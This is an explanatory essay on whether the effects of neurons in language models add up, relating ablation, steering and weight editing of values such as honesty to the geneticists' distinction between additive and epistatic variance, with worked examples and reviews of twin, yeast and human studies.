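# Additive and interacting effects of neurons in language models, and what they mean for editing a model's values

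## Background: what it means for effects to add up

Several causes are additive when their joint effect equals the sum of the effects that each has alone. Quantitative genetics, the study of how measurable traits such as height vary and pass from parents to offspring, has used additive models for about a century. Researchers who study the inside of language models now face the question of whether the effects of neurons are additive. Suppose that turning up any one of ten neurons makes a model slightly more honest, say by two points on some test. If the effects are additive, turning up all ten makes it twenty points more honest, and one could edit a model's values by finding many small changes that each have a desired effect and making them all at once. If the ten neurons are mostly redundant, or have an effect only in certain combinations, the sum of their separate effects will poorly predict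 what the edit does.

### Genes and polygenic traits

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, and nearly all of it is the same in everyone. A gene variant is a place where people differ, most often by a single letter. A trait is any measurable characteristic of a person, such as height, blood pressure or a score on a shyness questionnaire. A few traits depend on one gene, but most are polygenic, meaning that many variants each shift them a little. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* identified 12,111 separate variants associated with height in the DNA of 5.4 million people. Together, according to *The evolving landscape of pharmacogenomics*, they account for nearly all of the variation in height that common variants can explain.

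Human dispositions follow the same pattern. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and no single variant for extraversion. Earlier researchers looked for large effects from individual genes, such as the serotonin transporter gene, but almost none of their findings held up. Researchers began to find variants reliably only when samples passed 100,000 people. Many of these variants are also associated with differences in health, income or schooling. When one gene affects several traits, geneticists call it pleiotropy.

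Variance, the usual measure of how much individuals differ, is the average squared distance from the mean. Three people of 160, 170 and 180 cm have a variance of about 67 square centimetres, and three people of 170 cm have a variance of zero. Because variance describes a group, it can tell us how much of the difference in height among people goes with a gene, but not how many of one woman's 170 centimetres come from that gene. Genes can also interact, which geneticists call epistasis. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) argues that genes can interact in the body while most of the genetic variance in the population remains additive.

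### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) organises its account of this computation around the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text. The stream starts as a vector that represents the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

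Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to each earlier position and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current one. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron has two vectors of weights. The first, multiplied with the residual stream, yields a single number, and a non-linear function turns this number into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its second vector to the stream, scaled by the activation. The output of the whole layer is

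FFN(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ,

where nᵤ is the activation of neuron u and wᵤ its output vector. Each neuron thus has a fixed direction in which it pushes the stream, and the text determines how hard it pushes. Many recent models multiply in a second number, a gate, before the output. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, takes the value after the gate as the neuron's activation.

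After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the logits are roughly a sum of the components' contributions. This is the first reason to hope that the effects of neurons add up.

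It is debatable whether neurons are the right unit to count. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of more specific features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do, which makes neurons a reasonable place to start.

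### Four ways to intervene

Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Zero ablation is cruder because it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal running (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). Ablation can still be surprisingly selective. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which zeroing neurons specific to Chinese text made a model answer in English.

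Patching replaces an activation with another, usually the same component's activation on a different input. In an example from the same survey, researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. This single intervention changed two outputs, which is pleiotropy in a network. The pronouns in the model's text changed from female to male, and its verdict on the patient's risk of depression changed from "yes" to "no".

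Steering adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, changing the activation x to x + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that bring out the opposite behaviour. Setting α to zero undoes the change.

Weight editing changes the model itself, so it affects the model's responses to all later prompts. One method retrains selected weights towards a target behaviour, with a penalty for changing anything else. Another adds a task vector, which is a model's weights after some extra training minus its weights before. Zhang and colleagues judge weight edits stronger and more persistent than interventions on activations, which depend more on the prompt. However, a finding about activations does not show which weights to edit. *Weight Patching*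 (2026) points out that patching a component's activations can have an effect even when the component only passes on results from another part of the model, whose weights contain the capability.

### The additive model and the pairwise interaction

Let effect(i) be the change in a score when one makes change i alone. The additive model predicts that several changes made together have an effect equal to the sum of these numbers. For two changes, the error of that prediction is the pairwise interaction:

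I(i, j) = effect(i and j) − effect(i) − effect(j).

Yavuz applies this formula to neurons. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) applies it to larger parts of MLP layers and calls it epistasis, as geneticists do. One can also read the formula in terms of background, meaning the state of everything else when one makes a change. I(i, j) is the effect of i once j is in place, minus the effect of i by itself, so it is zero exactly when j does not change the effect of i.

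Suppose that one ablates two neurons and counts the points lost from an honesty score:

| | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| Mutual dependence | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Either of two redundant neurons can maintain most of the score by itself, so the score collapses only when both are removed. Mutually dependent neurons work only together, so once one is removed, removing the other doesn't lower the score further. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe additive, redundant and mutually dependent arrangements as ADDER, OR and AND gates, respectively. The signs of the interactions reverse if one starts with both neurons off and counts the points gained by switching them on. In the redundant pair, switching on either neuron then adds 5 points,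 but switching on both adds only 6, an interaction of −4. If honesty neurons are redundant, someone who turns them up one after another would see diminishing returns.

Testing components one at a time can miss redundancy. Chen and colleagues prove that disrupting parts of an intact run fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but only partly recovers OR gates, where any one input is enough. Restoring parts of a disrupted run only partly recovers AND gates instead. Redundancy may explain a null result in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026). The experiment set to zero the neurons whose activity best predicted hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and the hallucination rate changed by 0.0019, well within chance. These neurons were fewer than one in a thousand of the MLP neurons, and the paper attributes the result to many others carrying the same tendency. The result is equally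 consistent with the neurons' activity predicting hallucinations without causing them. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that scaling such neurons affected a different behaviour, over-compliance, so the outcome may also depend on which behaviour is measured.

Interactions in real networks can be much larger than the separate effects. Tzanakakis and colleagues removed rows of MLP output matrices. Each row determines what all the neurons in a layer write to one coordinate of the residual stream, so removing a row removes part of every neuron's output. In DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, removing one row raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.022, removing another raised it by 0.006, and removing both raised it by 2.04. In the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B, removing one row raised the loss by 287% and removing another raised it by 2%. Removing both raised it by only 2%,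 so the second removal cancelled nearly all the harm of the first. To check for a programming error, the team repeated the measurement with independent code and got the same values. But they had picked rows with extreme activations, so these results don't show how large interactions usually are.

Small interactions also matter when there are many of them. If ten neurons each add 2 points alone and each pair has an interaction of −0.2, a pair adds 3.8 points instead of 4, a difference that tests of single pairs would hardly reveal. But ten neurons form 45 pairs, so together they add 20 − 9 = 11 points instead of 20. If the interactions were positive as often as negative, they would cancel and leave the total near 20. Interactions that mostly share a sign are called directional, and their sum grows with the number of pairs, which increases much faster than the number of neurons. Groups of three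 or more neurons can also have higher-order interactions, which pairwise tests cannot detect.

Geneticists often use "additive" in a looser sense than a sum of separately measured effects. They fit the best additive formula to data in which many things vary at once, and each variant's weight reflects its average effect across all the backgrounds in the population. The two approaches can give very different results. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the strength of various combinations of ten rows in DNABERT-2, the sum of the single effects predicted the damage no better than guessing the average every time (an R² of −0.02). An additive formula with freely fitted weights accounted for about half of the variation.

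### Values, dispositions and scores

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A model's values, as defined here, are dispositions to favour some ends over others, for example to tell the truth when a falsehood would please the user more. This definition concerns only behaviour and implies nothing about experience. Honesty differs from accuracy. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, count a false assertion as a failure of honesty if the model represents the correct answer internally, rather than lacking it. They test for this with MASK, a benchmark that scores honesty separately from knowledge.

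Researchers can measure a model's disposition by having it rate questionnaire statements such as "I tell the truth even when it is unwelcome", by describing a scenario and recording which option it picks, or by letting it write freely and having people or another model judge the answers. Schwaba and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own personality tend to agree with their friends' ratings of them. Similar agreement can't be assumed for a language model after an edit, because the edit may change how the model fills in a questionnaire without changing how it behaves in a long conversation.

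A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the value, as Yavuz shows with questions of fact. He gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, questions about capital cities with two lettered options, and zeroed twelve neurons that he had selected for their effect. The margin, the logit of the right letter minus that of the wrong one, fell by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. The effects of the selected neurons added almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) and carried over to new questions. Even so, the neurons apparently held no information about particular capitals, because replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the answers. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them had removed a steady signal on which the answer depends.

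Similarly, a neuron whose removal lowers an honesty score may only help the model handle the test's two-option format. The study covered one small model and twenty questions, but a single such case is enough to show that even near-perfect additivity is no evidence that an edit has affected the value it was meant to change.

### How far the comparison with genetics goes

The basic comparison is apt. An honesty score, like height, is a single number that many causes may affect, most of them slightly, and the same causes also affect other traits. The arithmetic of interaction is the same in both fields.

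A gene variant has an average effect because it occurs in millions of people, each with a different set of other genes. When we average a neuron's effect over a thousand prompts in one language model, the text and activations vary but the weights stay the same. The average therefore does not show what the neuron would do if someone had also altered twenty other neurons, as happens in an edit of many neurons.

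The changes also differ in kind. Most genetic evidence for additivity comes from natural variants, the genetic differences that already exist between people. Ablation is closer to a gene knockout, in which a biologist disables a gene completely. According to *Beyond Mendel*, knockouts identify the genes that are critical to a trait but are a poor guide to why individuals differ. The twelve neurons in the capital-city experiment behave like such genes. They barely vary between questions, so they can explain very little of the difference between answers, yet removing them reduces the model's margin by a quarter. Similarly, a gene that everyone carries in the same form contributes nothing to the variance in height, even if a child would grow poorly without it.

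## Interaction in the mechanism and interaction in the variance

Even when two genes depend on each other completely in producing a trait, an additive formula can account for nearly all the differences between people in that trait. Geneticists use the word epistasis for interaction in both the mechanism and the variation, and much of the disagreement about epistasis comes from confusing the two. *A survey about methods dedicated to epistasis detection* traces biological epistasis to William Bateson, who used the term for cases where a variant of one gene conceals the effect of a variant of another. The term now covers any case in which the effect of one gene depends on another. Statistical epistasis, which the survey traces to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, is the variation in a population that remains after fitting the best additive formula. It depends on how common the gene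 variants are as well as on how the genes work.

### Two genes that work only together

*Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* (Hivert, Wray and Visscher, 2021) uses the colour of sweet pea flowers, which Bateson and his colleagues studied, as a textbook example. The flowers are purple if the plant carries the dominant version of each of two genes, and white otherwise.

A simplified version is enough to derive the main result. Let A be 1 in individuals that carry the first gene and 0 in those that do not, let B be the same for the second gene, and let the trait be

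y = AB.

The trait is 1 in carriers of both genes and 0 in everyone else. In an individual with neither gene, adding A or B alone changes nothing, but adding both raises the trait by 1. The pairwise interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and it is the same in every population because it compares an individual to a fixed reference genotype. *Survival of the Curviest* contrasts such measures with the population measure, the share of the variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained.

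To get the population measure, suppose that a fraction p of individuals carry A and a fraction q carry B, independently of each other. Among carriers of A, a fraction q also carry B, so their average trait is q. Those without A all have a trait of 0. The difference, q, is the weight of A in the best additive formula, and by the same reasoning the weight of B is p. The formula starts from the population average, pq, and adjusts it for each gene:

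prediction = pq + q(A − p) + p(B − q).

Subtracting this prediction from AB leaves (A − p)(B − q), the part that no additive formula can capture. A yes/no variable with frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p), and multiplying a variable by q multiplies its variance by q². Hence

additive variance = q²p(1 − p) + p²q(1 − q),

interaction variance = p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

The prediction and the remainder are uncorrelated, so the two variances add up to the total, pq(1 − pq). With both genes equally common, the results are:

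| Frequency of each gene | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Total variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 0.0099 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 0.1539 | 95% |

The mechanism is the same in all three rows, but the combinations of genes occur at different rates. At a frequency of 0.9, 81% of individuals have both genes, 18% have one and 1% have neither. The additive formula predicts 0.99, 0.09 and −0.81 for these groups, and the true values are 1, 0 and 0, so it is badly wrong only for the 1% who have neither. At a frequency of 0.1, 81% have neither gene, and the formula does well for them and for the 18% who have one. But it predicts 0.19 instead of 1 for the 1% who have both. They are the only ones with the trait, and nearly all the variance comes from them.

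People carry two copies of most genes, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a variant, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. *Beneath the surface of the sum* reports that when the trait is the product of the two copy counts, the additive model captures 17% of the variance if both variants have a frequency of 5%, and 80% if both have a frequency of 50%. The same arithmetic applies to two neurons that an experimenter leaves on with probabilities p and q and otherwise ablates.

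In some populations the additive share is zero. Let the trait be

y = (2A − 1)(2B − 1),

which is +1 in individuals with both genes or neither, and −1 in individuals with exactly one. If both genes have a frequency of 0.5, half the carriers of A have a trait of +1 and half have −1, so their average is 0. The average is also 0 among those without A. Neither gene has any weight in the additive formula, and all of the variance is interaction variance. A study that tested one gene at a time would find nothing, although the two genes together determine the trait exactly.

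This result depends on the frequencies being exactly balanced. If both genes have a frequency of 0.9, the additive share of the same mechanism is 78%. In *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits*, Lee, Vattikuti and Chow (2015) argue that an interacting gene has no weight in the additive formula only if its effects in different backgrounds cancel exactly, which they consider extremely unlikely. A search for additive effects will therefore usually find interacting genes too, but it won't show that they interact.

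### The average effect of a gene

The weights q and p in the derivation are what geneticists call average effects. The method behind them comes from *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (Fisher, 1918). Genes come in discrete versions, and it was unclear how they could produce traits that vary continuously, like height. Fisher explained such traits as the combined result of the environment and many genes with small effects, and he worked out how similar relatives should then be. The paper also introduced the term "variance" in its statistical sense (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018, *A century of variance*).

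A gene's average effect is the slope of the least-squares line through a plot of each individual's trait against their number of copies of the gene. Genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants associated with a trait, calculate this slope for each variant.

Lee and colleagues explain the same quantity in terms of interventions. It is the change in the trait from changing one gene and nothing else, taken as a weighted average over all the backgrounds in the population. For y = AB, adding A raises the trait by 1 in carriers of B and by 0 in everyone else, so the average effect is q, the fraction of the population that carries B. If half the population carries B, the average effect of A is one half, even though its effect in each individual is either 0 or 1.

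The average effect is therefore a property of a gene in a particular population. In the table above, the average effect of A is 0.1 in the first population and 0.9 in the third. Hivert and colleagues give a formula for a more general case, in which two genes have effects of their own and also interact:

average effect of A = a + (2q − 1)e.

Here a is the effect per copy of A in individuals with one copy of each version of the second gene, e is the strength of the interaction, and q is the frequency of the second gene. The interaction drops out only at q = 0.5. At any other frequency, the number that geneticists often misleadingly call the additive effect includes part of the interaction. Hill and colleagues note that if interactions are real, a gene's estimated effect may vary widely between populations, and a finding from one may fail to replicate in another. Fisher regarded this dependence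 on gene frequency as a kind of environmental influence. Price (1972) quotes him as writing that when one version of a gene becomes more common at another's expense, this "itself constitutes a change in the environment" of the species.

Fisher's decomposition of the variance follows from the regression. The line with the smallest squared error leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variance of the predictions and the variance of the remainder add up to the total genetic variance. The variance of the predictions is called the additive variance. Geneticists divide the rest into dominance variance, which comes from interactions between an individual's two copies of the same gene, and epistatic variance, which comes from interactions between different genes. Minimising the squared error makes the additive variance as large as possible, so the dominance and epistatic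 variances include only the effects of interactions that a straight line cannot fit. In the population where both genes have a frequency of 0.9, 95% of the variance is additive, even though all of it comes from a mechanism in which neither gene has an effect alone.

Specialists still have trouble with this terminology. The journal *eLife* rejected the first version of *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics*, by Smith, Darnell and colleagues, after a reviewer objected that it confused the classical additive variance with a quantity defined in the paper. Another reviewer shared the doubt but later ran simulations and concluded that the method's extra component corresponded closely to epistatic variance. The journal eventually accepted a revised version.

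### Why most of the variance is additive

Molecular biology suggests that genes interact everywhere, but in most measurements (described in the next section), most genetic variance is additive. Hill and colleagues considered two explanations. Interactions might be rarer or weaker than biologists think, or gene variants might occur at frequencies where even strong interactions produce mostly additive variance. Their theory concerns the second explanation.

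It begins with how common variants are. Every variant starts as a mutation in one individual. If natural selection ignores it, its frequency drifts up and down by chance, usually until it disappears. At any given time, the number of such mutations with frequency p is roughly proportional to 1/p, so most are rare. The version of a gene that increases a trait may be the new one or the old one. If both are equally likely, the frequency of the increasing version has the distribution

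f(p) ∝ 1/[p(1 − p)],

which is U-shaped, with most of its weight close to 0 and 1.

Hill and colleagues averaged the additive variance and the total genetic variance over this distribution for several kinds of gene action, and compared the results with two other cases: every gene at a frequency of 0.5, and all frequencies equally likely. The additive shares they expected were:

| How the genes work | All at 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
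|---|---|---|---|
| One gene, complete dominance | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Two genes that reverse each other's effect | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| Two genes, both needed (sweet pea) | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Two genes, either sufficient | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| 100 genes, any one sufficient | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the two-copy version of (2A − 1)(2B − 1). Its variance goes from having no additive part to being almost entirely additive, without any change in what the genes do.

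One reason is that when a variant is rare, almost everyone has either no copy or one copy, so the regression line has only two points to fit, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Lee and colleagues describe this as a nearly additive architecture evolving out of an intrinsically non-linear arrangement.

But rarity can also lower the additive share. For y = AB, the share is only 18% when both genes have a frequency of 0.1. Hill and colleagues answer that the additive share tends to be low only at frequencies where the total variance is also low. The total variance of y = AB is about fifteen times as large when both genes are at 0.9 as when both are at 0.1. Suppose a trait is the sum of many such pairs, and each gene is equally likely to have a frequency of 0.1 or 0.9. The pairs in which both genes are rare then contribute so little variance that 90% of the trait's genetic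 variance is additive.

The team also chose difficult cases for their argument, testing pairs of genes with extreme interactions that other researchers had reported from crosses between strains of animals or plants. For one pair, the additive share was 11% at a frequency of 0.5 and 85% under the U-shaped distribution. For another, it rose from zero to only 42%. Such crosses are a poor guide to natural populations. According to Hivert and colleagues, crossing two inbred strains typically gives every variant that differs between them a frequency of 0.5, which maximises the variance from interactions.

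The argument assumes that the frequencies at which interactions dominate are no more common than those at which they do not. Natural selection can break this assumption by keeping harmful variants rare. When Hill and colleagues modelled harmful recessive mutations, the additive share fell to 44%, though these mutations also contributed the least variance of all the kinds they modelled. *Beneath the surface of the sum* simulates a similar case, using whole genomes in which variants affect the trait only through interactions with one another. The additive model recovered more than 80% of the genetic variance when the variants came from the full range of frequencies, but less than half when every variant had a frequency below 20%.

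Redundancy among many genes is a more serious exception, as the last row of the table shows. If any one of a hundred genes is enough, nearly everyone has the trait, and the few who lack it do so because of a combination that no sum of single effects can represent. Hill and colleagues reply that genes for most traits cannot work this way, because siblings would then hardly resemble each other and traits would not respond steadily to selective breeding. That is a good reply for height or milk yield, but it relies on observations of inheritance, so it gives no reason to expect that neurons, which can also be redundant, are arranged differently.

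The frequency explanation has not passed a decisive test either. It implies that interactions should account for more of the variance in populations where variants have frequencies near 0.5. Hill and colleagues looked for this in studies of maize, comparing crosses of inbred lines with outbred populations. They found signs of more dominance variance in the crosses, but could neither accept nor reject the prediction for epistasis.

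### What the variance can and cannot reveal

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance*, argue that a large additive variance does not imply that interactions between genes are unimportant, although some geneticists have drawn that conclusion. They attribute the large additive part to the standard method, which fits it first and counts only the remaining variance as dominance or epistasis. An interaction would also absorb most of the variance if it were fitted first.

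The two-gene example confirms this. Suppose the trait is instead purely additive, y = A + B, with both genes at a frequency of 0.9. When the product AB is the only predictor, it accounts for 95% of the variance. This is the same figure as before because the squared correlation between AB and A + B is the same whichever one is the trait. Someone who fitted the product first could report that the trait was 95% epistatic, although the genes do not interact.

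Huang and Mackay built two alternatives to the standard coding, which counts copies of a variant as 0, 1 or 2. Their dominance coding treats one copy the same as two. Their epistatic coding gives each variant a value of −1, 0 or 1 and multiplies the values of two variants. They simulated 5,000 individuals with 1,000 variants, whose frequencies followed the U-shaped distribution, and made the variants' effects additive, dominant or epistatic. Each coding captured a large part of the genetic variance, almost always more than 40%, even when it didn't match the type of effect simulated.

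Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise with the heights of 5,497 people of European ancestry. For the dominance coding they assumed that the rarer version of every variant was recessive, and for the epistatic coding they paired variants at random. Neither choice has any biological basis, yet both codings were estimated to account for a substantial part of the variation in height, and for more of it than the standard coding. By the reasoning they criticise, this would prove that additive gene action is unimportant for height.

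Hill and colleagues had already distinguished gene action from variance, so most of their claims survive Huang and Mackay's critique. Visscher, one of Hill's two coauthors, later wrote with Hivert and Wray that a large additive variance is compatible with a highly interactive mechanism. The additive coding also has a special status because parents pass on single copies of genes and most combinations break up in the next generation. The additive variance therefore largely determines how similar relatives are and how fast a population responds to selection. Huang and Mackay agree, and describe their own codings as useless except as illustrations. Hill and colleagues can still claim that additive models are the right tool for breeding and for finding genes, and that interactions will be hard to detect in natural populations, but they cannot infer from the variance that genes act independently.

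Huang and Mackay show that the mechanism can't be inferred from shares of variance, but they don't show that interactions are strong. To find out how genes work together, they recommend identifying the genes and testing them directly, for instance by editing specific genes in a defined genetic background. Lee and colleagues offer some independent evidence that interactions are often weak. Estimates of genetic effects from East Asian and European samples are strongly correlated, although the frequencies of variants differ between the two populations. If effects depended heavily on genetic background, the average effects should differ more. Lee and colleagues add that most common variants change a trait only slightly, and that departures from additivity should be even smaller for such small changes. Both points concern common natural variants, so they don't extend to large interventions such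 as disabling a gene or zeroing a neuron.

With a neural network, one can measure how the response to one input depends on another, instead of inferring it from variance. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) tests this on 10,000 simulated genomes with 64 genes and five traits. The traits' additive shares ranged from 100% to 12%. The team trained a small network to predict the traits, then calculated for each genome how strongly the network's output would respond to a small change in each gene. Averaged over genomes, these responses closely matched the true additive effects for all five traits. The team estimated the interactions from how much the response to one gene changed with the state of another. These estimates were about 0.86 times the true size, and the team suspects that a training penalty on large weights caused the shortfall.

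The genes here were inputs to the network, so the test does not show whether neurons interact. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the main test had no environmental noise and every gene had a frequency of 0.5, where the interaction term in the average effect is zero. At other frequencies, the averaged responses would have mixed additive effects with interactions, as Fisher's regression does.

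## What genetic data show about additive variance

Additive variance makes up more than half of the genetic variance in most of the traits and species that geneticists have measured, and nearly all of it in many. Hill and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2008 from a survey of farm animals, laboratory animals and human twins. At the time, geneticists knew few of the genes that affect these traits, so the evidence came from comparing relatives. Researchers have since read the DNA of thousands of yeast strains and hundreds of thousands of people, which allows more direct tests.

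### Evidence from relatives

Heritability is a trait's additive genetic variance divided by its total variance, which includes variance due to the environment. Breeders estimate it from how closely relatives resemble each other, or from how fast a trait responds to selection. If heritability is 0.5, dominance, epistasis and the environment together account for the other half of the total variance, so at least half of the genetic variance is additive. Egg weight in poultry and the fat content of cow's milk have heritabilities of about 0.5. In laboratory animals the averages are lower, from 0.46 for bodily form to 0.26 for life-history traits such as fertility. When heritability is lower, interactions could account for more of the variance, but the environment may account for all the variance that isn't additive.

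Repeated measurements limit how much of the genetic variance can be non-additive. A sow's litters all depend on the same maternal genes, so the correlation between litter sizes reflects all of the genetic variance, including interactions, plus any lasting effects of her environment. Hill and colleagues note that this correlation is only slightly higher than the heritability, so most of the genetic variance must be additive. A similar comparison of bristle numbers on different segments of the fruit fly's abdomen gives an additive share of about 80%.

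For people, the survey relied on twin correlations for 86 traits. Identical twins share all their genes. Fraternal twins share half of the additive effects but only a quarter of the pairwise interactions, because they must have both variants in common. Let A, I and C be the shares of the variance due to additive effects, pairwise interactions and the environment that twins share. The expected correlations are

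identical twins: A + I + C,

fraternal twins: A/2 + I/4 + C.

The average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the exact two-to-one ratio expected without interactions or a shared environment. But the same correlations would result if additive effects (A) explained 0.28 of the variance, interactions (I) 0.20 and shared environment (C) 0.10. Interactions raise the ratio above two, a shared environment lowers it, and the two effects can cancel. Two correlations cannot determine three unknowns, so the data don't rule out such a cancellation, though Hill and colleagues reasonably consider it unlikely.

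Interactions can have a large effect on a trait's average even when their variance is negligible. When close relatives mate, their offspring tend to do worse on traits related to survival and reproduction. This decline, called inbreeding depression, implies directional dominance, meaning that across many genes, having two different versions is on average better than the midpoint between the two matching pairs. Suppose that complete inbreeding lowers a trait by 10 units, and that n genes contribute equally to the loss. Each contributes 10/n, and the dominance variance before inbreeding is n × (10/n)² = 100/n. With ten genes the variance is 10, and with a thousand it is only 0.1, but the loss is 10 units in both cases. Hill and colleagues conclude that inbreeding depression is not evidence of a large dominance variance. By the same arithmetic, a small dominance variance is not evidence that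 the effects of many simultaneous changes will be additive.

### Natural variants and deleted genes in yeast

Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, studied 4,390 offspring of a cross between a laboratory yeast strain and a vineyard strain. They read each offspring's DNA and measured 20 growth traits from the size of its colonies after 48 hours. Additive effects accounted for a median of 43% of the variance in these traits, and interactions between pairs of genes for 9%. The interactions contributed no more than half as much as the additive effects in any trait.

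The yeast came from a cross between two strains, so each variant had a frequency of about one half. The additive majority therefore can't be a by-product of extreme gene frequencies, as it might be in a natural population. At a frequency of one half, pairs of genes that affect a trait only in combination would produce twice as much additive variance as interaction variance. The ratio in yeast was nearly five to one. Bloom and colleagues also favoured traits in which earlier data suggested interactions, so the 9% they attributed to interactions may be too high for growth traits in general. However, another 9% of the variance came from repeatable differences between strains that neither component captured, and some of this may be due to interactions among three or more genes.

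The team also found 797 places in the genome with additive effects, the largest of which explained 26% of the variance in a trait. When they searched all pairs, they found 205 interactions, the largest of which explained 3.3%. In 189 of these pairs, at least one member also had an additive effect, as one would expect from Lee and colleagues' argument.

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, found many interactions between yeast genes, which seems at first to conflict with the evidence that genetic variance is mostly additive. They impaired genes two at a time, making about 23 million double mutants that covered 5,416 genes. They deleted genes that yeast can live without and, for essential genes, used damaged versions that work poorly at higher temperatures. They then compared each double mutant's growth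 with the growth expected from the two single mutants. About 550,000 combinations grew worse than expected and about 350,000 grew better. In the most extreme cases, yeast survived the loss of either gene but died without both, as expected if each gene can do the other's job. The essential genes had five times as many interactions as the rest.

These results are compatible because the two teams altered different things and measured different quantities. Bloom and colleagues studied variants from two healthy strains, and most of these variants change growth only slightly. Costanzo and colleagues removed or damaged whole genes, which reveals any other genes that can do the same job. Costanzo's team also counted interactions, whereas Bloom's measured how much interactions contributed to the variance. A lethal pair of deletions contributes nothing to the variance of a population in which no member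 carries either deletion. Costanzo's team found 900,000 interactions among 23 million double mutants, or about 4%, so the typical pair showed no detectable interaction, although the typical gene interacted with many others. Ablating neurons in pairs is the equivalent of the deletion experiment, so researchers who do it should expect similar results.

Other crosses have produced larger non-additive shares. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* reports that dominance accounts for about a quarter of the genetic variance in pigs, rats and mice. That figure excludes the 159 of 584 measured traits that had little or no dominance variance, so the share across all traits must be lower. *Extensive impact of low-frequency variants on the phenotypic landscape at population-scale* reports that dominance and epistasis together account for about a third of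 the variance in hybrids between many yeast strains. *A Genome-Wide Association Analysis Reveals Epistatic Cancellation of Additive Genetic Variance* describes a trait with little additive variance and a large epistatic variance, root length in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*.

An experiment with mice and rats comes closest to adding up separate changes. *The mystery of missing heritability* (Zuk, Hechter and colleagues, 2012) describes how Shao and colleagues studied strains in which breeders had replaced one chromosome with the matching one from a donor strain. If chromosomes had additive effects, the effects of these replacements would add up to the whole difference between the two strains. For dozens of traits, the sum was far too large, with a median excess of eight times. Replacing a whole chromosome is a much bigger change than a single natural variant because it changes many variants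 at once, but the experiment shows that the effects of naturally occurring DNA can fail to add when they come in large blocks.

### Common variants in people

Most recent human studies use unrelated people, who don't share a household. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more genetic variants than others. By testing whether those pairs are also more alike in height, researchers can estimate how much of the variance in height is associated with common variants. They can also estimate the shares associated with dominance and interactions by adding a separate measure of genetic similarity for each.

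Zhu and colleagues applied this method to dominance in 2015, using 79 traits in 6,715 people. They estimated that dominance accounted for 3% of the variance on average, about a fifth of the additive share, but the standard error was as large as the estimate. Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (2020), using 70 traits in 254,679 members of the UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. They attributed 20.7% of the variance to additive effects and 0.1% to dominance, with a standard error of 0.1% for dominance. In *Analysis of genetic dominance in the UK Biobank* (2021), Palmer, Zhou and colleagues used a different method on 1,060 traits and found that dominance accounted for a median of 0.06% of the variance. They also identified 175 places in the genome with clear dominance, including a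 well-known variant for red hair, but these add almost nothing to the total variance.

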